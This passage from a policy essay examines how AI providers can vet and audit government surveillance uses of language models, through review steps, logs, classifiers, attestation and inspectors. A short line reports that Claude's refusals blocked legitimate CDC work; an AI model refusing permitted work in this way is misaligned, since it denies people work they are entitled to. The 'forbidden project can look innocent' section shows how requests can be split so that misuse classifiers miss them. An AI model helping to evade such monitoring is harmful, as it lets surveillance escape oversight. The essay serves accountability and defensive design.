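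The influence argument is hard to disprove, because a provider can always claim that things would be worse without it. The provider could make the claim testable by writing down, before signing, what it expects to change and by when. For example, it might expect the agency to open its logs to an inspector within a year, and plan not to renew the contract if that doesn't happen. The UN principles support something like this, since a company that stays while abuse continues should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce it.

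### Which questions should a provider ask?

None of the four lines is good enough alone, but they fail in different cases, so a provider can use them in sequence. Some steps depend on facts that a provider can investigate, while others depend on values that better investigation won't settle.

| Step | Question | What the answer rests on | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who will use the results, and who else could get them? | Evidence: contracts, resellers, reports on the agency | Refuses if the customer won't say, or if the agency has seriously abused similar tools |
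| 2 | Will the model handle data about identifiable people? | Evidence: the project plan and sample data | Applies its ordinary terms if not |
| 3 | Is the aim to identify, rank or punish people for lawful speech, belief or association? | Evidence about the aim; a value judgement that no government should get this help | Refuses, whatever the law allows |
| 4 | Does each person in the data face individual suspicion, where did the data come from, and what happens to those the model picks out? | Evidence: legal documents, data sources, the agency's procedures | Writes the answers into the contract as limits |
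| 5 | Is the data relevant, and is the treatment fair? | Value judgement | Refuses, or removes the unrelated data and the automatic penalties |
| 6 | Who outside the agency can examine the work and stop it? | Evidence: the overseer's legal powers, access and past decisions | Requires access for an overseer if there is none |
| 7 | Is that oversight good enough, given how many people a mistake could hurt and whether anyone could undo the damage? | Evidence about the scale of harm; a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable | Refuses, or begins with a small trial |
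| 8 | Could the provider find out about misuse and withdraw the model? | Evidence: how the model reaches the agency | Prefers a hosted model, or demands stronger oversight |

The steps are in this order because the early ones take little effort and settle most requests. An agency that wants help drafting letters would need no review past step 2 if the letters contain no personal data.

Step 3 is the most controversial because it overrides an elected government's decision. It is there because people need to be able to criticise and replace the officials who made that decision. Someone who trusts the courts more than companies could reasonably drop it and rely on steps 5 to 7. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that whether AI should identify bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", and the same worry applies to surveillance. A provider can partly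 address this worry by publishing the questions, having two reviewers answer them separately and recording why it approved or refused each request.

The suspect's phone passes every step, and the warrant satisfies most of step 4. The welfare fraud score passes if the agency uses only relevant records, an inspector reads each file and a regulator can examine the model. The visa screening would probably fail at step 5, because it covers every applicant without suspicion and most of what people post is irrelevant to a visa. A reviewer who gave more weight to security might let it continue to step 6. The location data on a whole city also fails at step 5, but the office could return with a court order for the phones of named suspects.

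The contractor with the unexplained database has to answer step 1 first. If the points are for visits to the city's swimming pools, the provider can write the code. It would be unreasonable to ask everyone who wants a database to explain it, so the provider needs a trigger for the question, such as fields for a person's religion, police record or political activity.

The provider should ask what the police need to know from the protest posts. If they want to plan road closures, the model can count posts by place and date and discard the account names. Anthropic's policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis of this sort. If the police insist on the names, step 3 applies unless they can show that particular people are suspected of planning violence.

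## How can compliance be checked after deployment?

A provider that writes limits into a contract still has to find out whether the agency follows them. How the model reached the agency mainly determines what anyone can see. In this table, the agency's inspector is an official, such as an inspector general, who works inside government but outside the ordinary chain of command. An outside regulator could be a data protection authority or one of the bodies that enforce the EU's AI Act.

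| Route | Provider | Integrator or cloud company | Agency's inspector | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Requests and answers, unless the contract restricts access | Not involved | The agency's records, including what officials did with the answers | Documents it can compel from the agency and the provider |
| Commercial cloud | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company allows, sometimes only totals | The account, the amount of use and, if its terms allow, the requests | The same as for a direct contract | Documents from all three organisations |
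| Integrator | Requests from the contractor's product, often without the agency's name | The whole product, its data sources and often how staff use it | The product's logs and the decisions that followed | Documents from the agency and the contractor |
| Air-gapped network | Nothing, unless cleared staff or agreed reports pass information out | Whatever its staff on the site can see | Everything the agency logs, if the inspector has clearance | Usually nothing |
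| Downloaded open weights | Download counts at most | Its own product, if the agency hired one | Whatever the agency chose to log | The agency's documents, and complaints from people affected |

Of the four, only the inspector can follow a case along every route from the data to the person it affected.

### Usage logs and misuse classifiers

A usage log records who sent each request and when, and usually the contents of the request and the answer. Providers also run misuse classifiers, programs that score each request for signs of a forbidden use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that do this in real time and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The version for national security agencies only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

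OpenAI relies on its own classifiers to check that the Pentagon keeps to the company's limits, but in its published account of the deal, it doesn't explain who sees an alert on a classified network or whether anyone outside that network learns of it.

Classifiers also produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited. A classifier that detects 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 prohibited requests and about 100,000 permitted ones.

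- It catches 950 prohibited requests and misses 50.
- It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 requests, which makes 99,990 false alarms.
- Reviewers face 100,940 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

At five minutes per alert, reading them all would keep more than 1,000 reviewers busy full time. If a stronger, slower model reread every alert, kept 90% of the real ones and discarded 99% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 855 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which about 20 people could read. This assumes that the stronger model doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes, which it may well do if both were trained on similar examples.

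Sorting alerts by project helps even more. Suppose all 1,000 prohibited requests come from one project that sends 2,000 requests a day. The classifier would flag 960 of its requests, or 48%, compared with about 1% for an ordinary project. But if the project shares an integrator's account with other customers who send 98,000 harmless requests a day, the classifier would flag just under 2% of the account's traffic, which is easy to miss.

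Mistaken alerts also harm customers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that people appealed 52,000 account bans in the second half of 2025 and that the company reversed 1,700 of them, about 3%. This isn't an error rate, because some people banned by mistake probably never appealed, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Wrongly cutting off a health ministry would do much more damage than wrongly banning one subscriber, so a person needs to review the evidence before a provider acts against a state customer.

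### Why can a forbidden project look innocent?

Grouping alerts works only if the classifier recognises at least some of the prohibited requests. The Office of Civic Order, the invented agency that was looking for protest organisers, could divide its work into requests like these:

1. Translate this post.
2. Fill in this form with the author's likely age, district and job.
3. Do these two forms describe the same person?
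4. Fix the code that sorts this table by its last column.
5. Turn these notes into one page.

A market research company might send all five. If the classifier classifies them as harmless, it will flag about 1% of the office's requests, the same rate as for everyone else. Hall's tests found a similar weakness in leading models, which almost always complied with requests to make a routine change to a program openly written for repression.

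Reviewing the whole project would need information that no single request contains:

- a written purpose, agreed before the work starts
- an identifier on every request, so that the provider can group a project's requests across accounts and contractors
- the project's standing instructions and templates, and a list of the databases it uses
- an account of who receives the answers and what they do with them

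A reviewer can compare the declared purpose with actual use. If a government office said it would translate tenders but sends the same form two million times, once for each adult in the country, the reviewer has good reason to ask why.

The amount of use alone would sometimes raise the question of whether a government is complying, without anyone reading a prompt. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, drafted contract terms that counted prompts, answers and logs as government data. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* excluded technical figures such as token counts, which measure how much text a model processes, unless they revealed something about the government's use. A separate count for each project might reveal that, and so be government data. Counts also can't distinguish a loyalty ranking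 from a tool that sorts two million responses to a public consultation.

### Summaries that hide individual requests

A provider can use a model to study how people use its service without letting staff read their conversations. Anthropic introduced such a system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Staff see only groups above a minimum size.

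Such summaries can reveal uses that nobody thought to write a classifier for. They could show, for example, that a customer who bought a translation service mostly asks for profiles of named people, but not whether a court approved those profiles.

The minimum group size protects privacy well when millions of people use a service, but it causes problems when the customer is a state. If each group must include several customers, one agency's unusual project disappears from the results. If the provider runs the tool on a single agency, a group title such as "profiles of mosque members in the northern district" could itself be a state secret. The tool could instead run inside the agency's network and send its summaries to an inspector with security clearance. No provider is publicly known to have done this for a security agency.

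### What happened when a supplier asked to audit a government?

An audit right is a contract term that lets the provider, or an independent auditor, examine the customer's records. In one instructive recent case, Italy's intelligence agencies used Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon that breaks into phones. In early 2025, Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, became known as one of several suspected targets in Italy.

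COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies, investigated. *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, translates the committee's findings on the system's records. Each operator had to log in with a username and password. An audit log on the agencies' own servers recorded every operation, including Paragon's maintenance visits. The agencies could delete the data they had collected on a target, but the committee understood that they could not alter the audit log. Paragon could not see whom the agencies targeted.

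The committee visited the agencies on 7 May. Its June report, the Italian Parliament's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), concluded that the intelligence services had not used Graphite against Cancellato. Osservatorio Nessuno objected that anyone with enough access to the agencies' servers could have tampered with the log, and that only an independent forensic examination could rule this out.

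The visits took place 96 days after the story broke, and the delay strengthened this objection. The logs still existed, but they would not have survived under a rule that required agencies to keep them for only 90 days.

Paragon offered to help determine whether someone had used its system against Cancellato, and says it ended its Italian contracts when the authorities declined. Amante's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* reports that Italian intelligence sources called the proposed audit invasive and impossible to verify. They said that an audit by a private foreign company would have exposed secret data and badly damaged the agencies' reputation among foreign intelligence services. According to the committee's report, however, the agencies themselves decided to end the contract.

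In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already found traces of Graphite on the phone.

This doesn't prove the Italian logs were false. The committee had also learned that Paragon's contracts did not exclude Italian numbers from targeting, so another government's agency could have hacked the phone. Even a perfect log from one customer doesn't record what other customers did. Paragon knew who all its customers were, so it would have been better placed to narrow down the suspects.

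An AI provider could avoid some disputes over compliance by agreeing with the government agency on an auditor before the sale. The auditor would need security clearance. The contract would need to state what can trigger an audit, how long the agency must keep its logs and what happens if it refuses an audit. If the provider waits for an accusation before asking for an audit, the agency has a strong reason to refuse.

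### Certificates and cleared staff

Certificates are cheaper than audits, but their value for checking compliance depends on what they cover. In June 2025 the US government authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal security standard for cloud services. That is good evidence that the service protects government data, but it doesn't show what officials do with Claude.

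A senior official could instead sign a yearly statement that the agency has kept to the contract's limits. This would cost little and make a named person answerable for a lie. But a truthful statement can still mislead. The Pentagon doesn't count buying Americans' location data in bulk as mass domestic surveillance, so an official could honestly certify that the department had done none in a year when it made such purchases.

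Some providers also send security-cleared staff to work with the agency, as OpenAI says it does at the Pentagon. People on site can learn a project's purpose, which logs rarely record, and ask questions when something seems wrong.

However, the companies' engineers see only the projects that officials show them, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers what they learned. Their main job is to make the customer's projects work. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. An engineer who has spent months improving a surveillance system may be slow to report it. A separate safety researcher, with written permission to take concerns to the agency's inspector, would be a better check.

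### Models trained to refuse

A model that refuses to rank citizens by loyalty will also refuse on networks that the provider can't see, and outsiders can test for this refusal before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. An independent body could use the same method to measure how often a model refuses to profile dissidents, and publish the results without revealing anything about an agency's work.

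The results for Claude would stay valid until the agency installed a new model, because a deployed version doesn't change by itself. Each replacement also gives the provider a chance to check compliance and renegotiate, since an agency that wants the better model has a reason to cooperate.

Training a model to refuse doesn't create a record for the provider. On an air-gapped network, only the agency sees the refusal, and it can reword the request or load a different model. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as Claude's did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

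Governments are also becoming less tolerant of refusals. The GSA's March draft would have barred a model from refusing requests because of the provider's own policies (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June draft, published for comment, dropped both that rule and the irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose". But it would still let the government test models without notice for "ideological dogma", and an official could describe a refusal to profile protesters that way.

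### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A log is tamper-evident if each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, which is a short code that a program calculates from that entry's text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different code, so if someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

Someone with full control of the server could alter the log and recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. An agency could send it to a court every evening. The court learns nothing about the prompts, because nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to a long text. If an inspector recalculates the chain a year later and gets a different result for the same evening, someone has changed the log.

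This would have helped in Italy, where the agencies held the audit log themselves. With a fingerprint from before the story broke, the committee could have checked for later tampering instead of accepting assurances. But fingerprints can show only that nobody changed the log, not that it is complete, because an agency could run a second copy of the model with no log.

### Which model and software are running?

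Hardware attestation deals with part of this problem. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with the key. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the approved version's. A match shows that the machine is running the approved model with its logging software and classifier attached.

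The provider could also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to machines that pass this check. Someone who copied the encrypted files to an unapproved machine would then be unable to run the model. A signed attestation report is small and contains no prompts, so a cleared officer could inspect it and carry it off an air-gapped network.

Attestation shows which software a server is running, but not what the software is used for. A government could still use an approved model with an approved logger to grade two million people. The server's owner can also attack the processor physically, and an intelligence agency has unlimited access to its own servers. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the connection to the memory. No state customer is publicly known to have accepted attestation as proof of how it uses a language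 model.

### Inspectors, courts and regulators

Public officials with legal powers can check what happens after the model answers, such as whether an analyst read the file or a family lost its benefits. Governments already have this kind of oversight. A US oversight board reviewed the NSA's phone records programme, and New Zealand's inspector-general reviewed the intelligence services' use of AI.

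An inspector can't read everything, and random samples miss rare abuses. If an inspector reads 300 randomly chosen requests and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of violations is probably below 1%. But if one request in 10,000 is prohibited, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is about 97%. The inspector would need to read about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding one. Reading project descriptions is much easier. One person could review the descriptions of all 400 projects at an agency in a few months, which is another reason to require identifiers and written purposes.

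Courts can compel evidence and stop a programme, but usually only after someone brings a case. That is difficult for people who don't know the programme has affected them, such as those flagged by the Dutch SyRI system. A duty to notify people once secrecy is no longer necessary would lead to more cases.

Data protection authorities can act without a claimant, but their powers often stop at national security.

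Inspectors also depend on the agency's definitions. An inspector who uses "mass domestic surveillance" as the Pentagon does could read every log and correctly report no violations under that definition, even if the provider would find some under its own. A contract should therefore define the term for inspectors and include examples of what does and doesn't count.

### End-use checks and whistleblowers

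US export officials also visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods, before granting a licence or after the shipment arrives, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. If officials can't complete a check, the government can add the buyer to a public list that makes later purchases harder, which gives buyers a reason to allow visits.

Language models are harder to check in this way than machines. An inspector can find a machine in a factory and read its serial number, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so finding the original doesn't show that no copies were made. A useful visit would have to examine the attestation reports, the logs and the list of projects. End-use checks also depend on one government inspecting buyers in another country, so they don't cover a US provider's sales to a US agency. A provider could write similar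 visits into its contract with a foreign ministry and supply each new version of the model only if the visits take place.

Whistleblowers have the best record of exposing surveillance by state customers, including the recording of Palestinians' calls. They can explain what a project is for and who ordered it, and they sometimes know that officials have lied to an auditor. But they often act only after harm has occurred, and they can go to prison for disclosing classified information.

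AI may also leave fewer people who could report violations, because a small office with a language model can do work that once took many agents. Those who remain, including the provider's staff with security clearances, need a lawful way to report to an inspector or a legislative committee outside the agency.

### Can someone check without being able to interfere?

Governments have good reasons not to let a supplier watch their work. An army's prompts may show what it plans to attack, and a spy who gets into the supplier's systems could read them. In a March 2026 court filing, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic's access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would introduce an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

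Anthropic answered the charge of sabotage in an April court filing, saying that it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). That is a good answer, but it also means that Anthropic can't check whether the Pentagon keeps its promises. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the exclusion.

This conflict is easier to resolve if the contract separates the power to read requests from the power to change the model or shut it down. Checking compliance requires only the power to read, and someone other than the provider can do it. Claude's safeguard for national security agencies is already close to this design, because it records a risk score for every prompt and can't affect the model. An inspector general with the right clearance could read the scores, examine the worst cases and tell Anthropic only whether the department had kept to the limits. Anthropic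 would have to trust the inspector, but it would no longer rely entirely on the officials who use the model.

The provider also needs a way to respond if a check finds violations. A sudden shutdown could endanger soldiers, and a government can legitimately reject a supplier for fear of one. The provider could instead withhold the next model and let the licence expire after a notice period. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, since President Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. Anyone the agency was monitoring unlawfully would remain exposed during that time unless the inspector had the power to stop the project sooner.

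Privacy also limits checking outside classified work. A hospital's prompts contain medical records, so a provider that read them all to look for surveillance would itself be surveilling patients. GSA's June proposal would limit human access to government data. The European Commission's guidelines say that checks on misuse must not become general monitoring of customers.

Both rules are compatible with having software scan the requests and people read only those connected to a specific warning sign. A developer can also ask for a project's purpose at the start without monitoring the customer. The European Commission expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards, which could give a regulator grounds to object if an agency removed a classifier to score people unlawfully.

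In US procurement, it is currently mostly the government that checks the AI provider. Under GSA's June proposal, the government could test a model without warning, and contractors would have to make records of the model's reasoning auditable and normally give 30 days' notice before replacing the model. Pullin and colleagues describe no matching right for a provider to check on the agency.

If only one provider asks for such a right, it may lose the contract to one that doesn't. The Pentagon said in March 2026 that it would convene a working group of AI companies, cloud companies and its own officials. OpenAI expected the group to discuss privacy, among other things. The group would be a sensible place to agree on one inspection clause for every supplier.

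### The strongest feasible package for each route

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that its view of highly sensitive work may "appropriately be limited" and looks to government officials to oversee high-risk uses. The packages below apply a similar idea to each route, giving the inspector more to do where the provider sees less.

| Route | Strongest feasible package | What it would still miss |
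|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Registered projects, logs, classifiers that group alerts by project, and an agreed auditor who can follow up warning signs | What officials do with the answers outside the system, and work they move to another model |
| Commercial cloud | The same, with the cloud company obliged to pass project identifiers and serious alerts to the provider | Projects split among several accounts or cloud companies |
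| Integrator | Separate logs for each agency, a named purpose for each product, audits of the contractor, and loss of access for false reports | Agencies that mislead the contractor, and parts of the product that use other companies' models |
| Air-gapped network | Tests before delivery, encrypted weights, attestation, tamper-evident logs with fingerprints held by a court, a cleared inspector, and cleared staff who may report to that inspector | Abuse that the inspector accepts as lawful, physical attacks on the hardware, and unrecorded work on other models |
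| Downloaded open weights | Training to refuse, published tests of that training, duties on any integrator, and inspectors with power over the agency | Nearly everything, if the agency retrains the model and no inspector has access |

The direct contract package could start soon, because providers already have most of the tools and registering projects is mainly paperwork. The air-gapped package is much harder. Engineers have built each technical part separately, but no agency is publicly known to run them all together for a language model, and the agency has to consent to each one. A provider that can't get the full package should insist first on the cleared inspector, because logs and attestation reports are of little use if nobody independent reads them.

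Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it has no influence over how an agency uses them. Only the law that governs the agency can then require the agency to keep logs or admit inspectors. A legislature could apply these requirements to every AI model an agency uses, so they would still apply if the agency moved work from a hosted service to a downloaded model.
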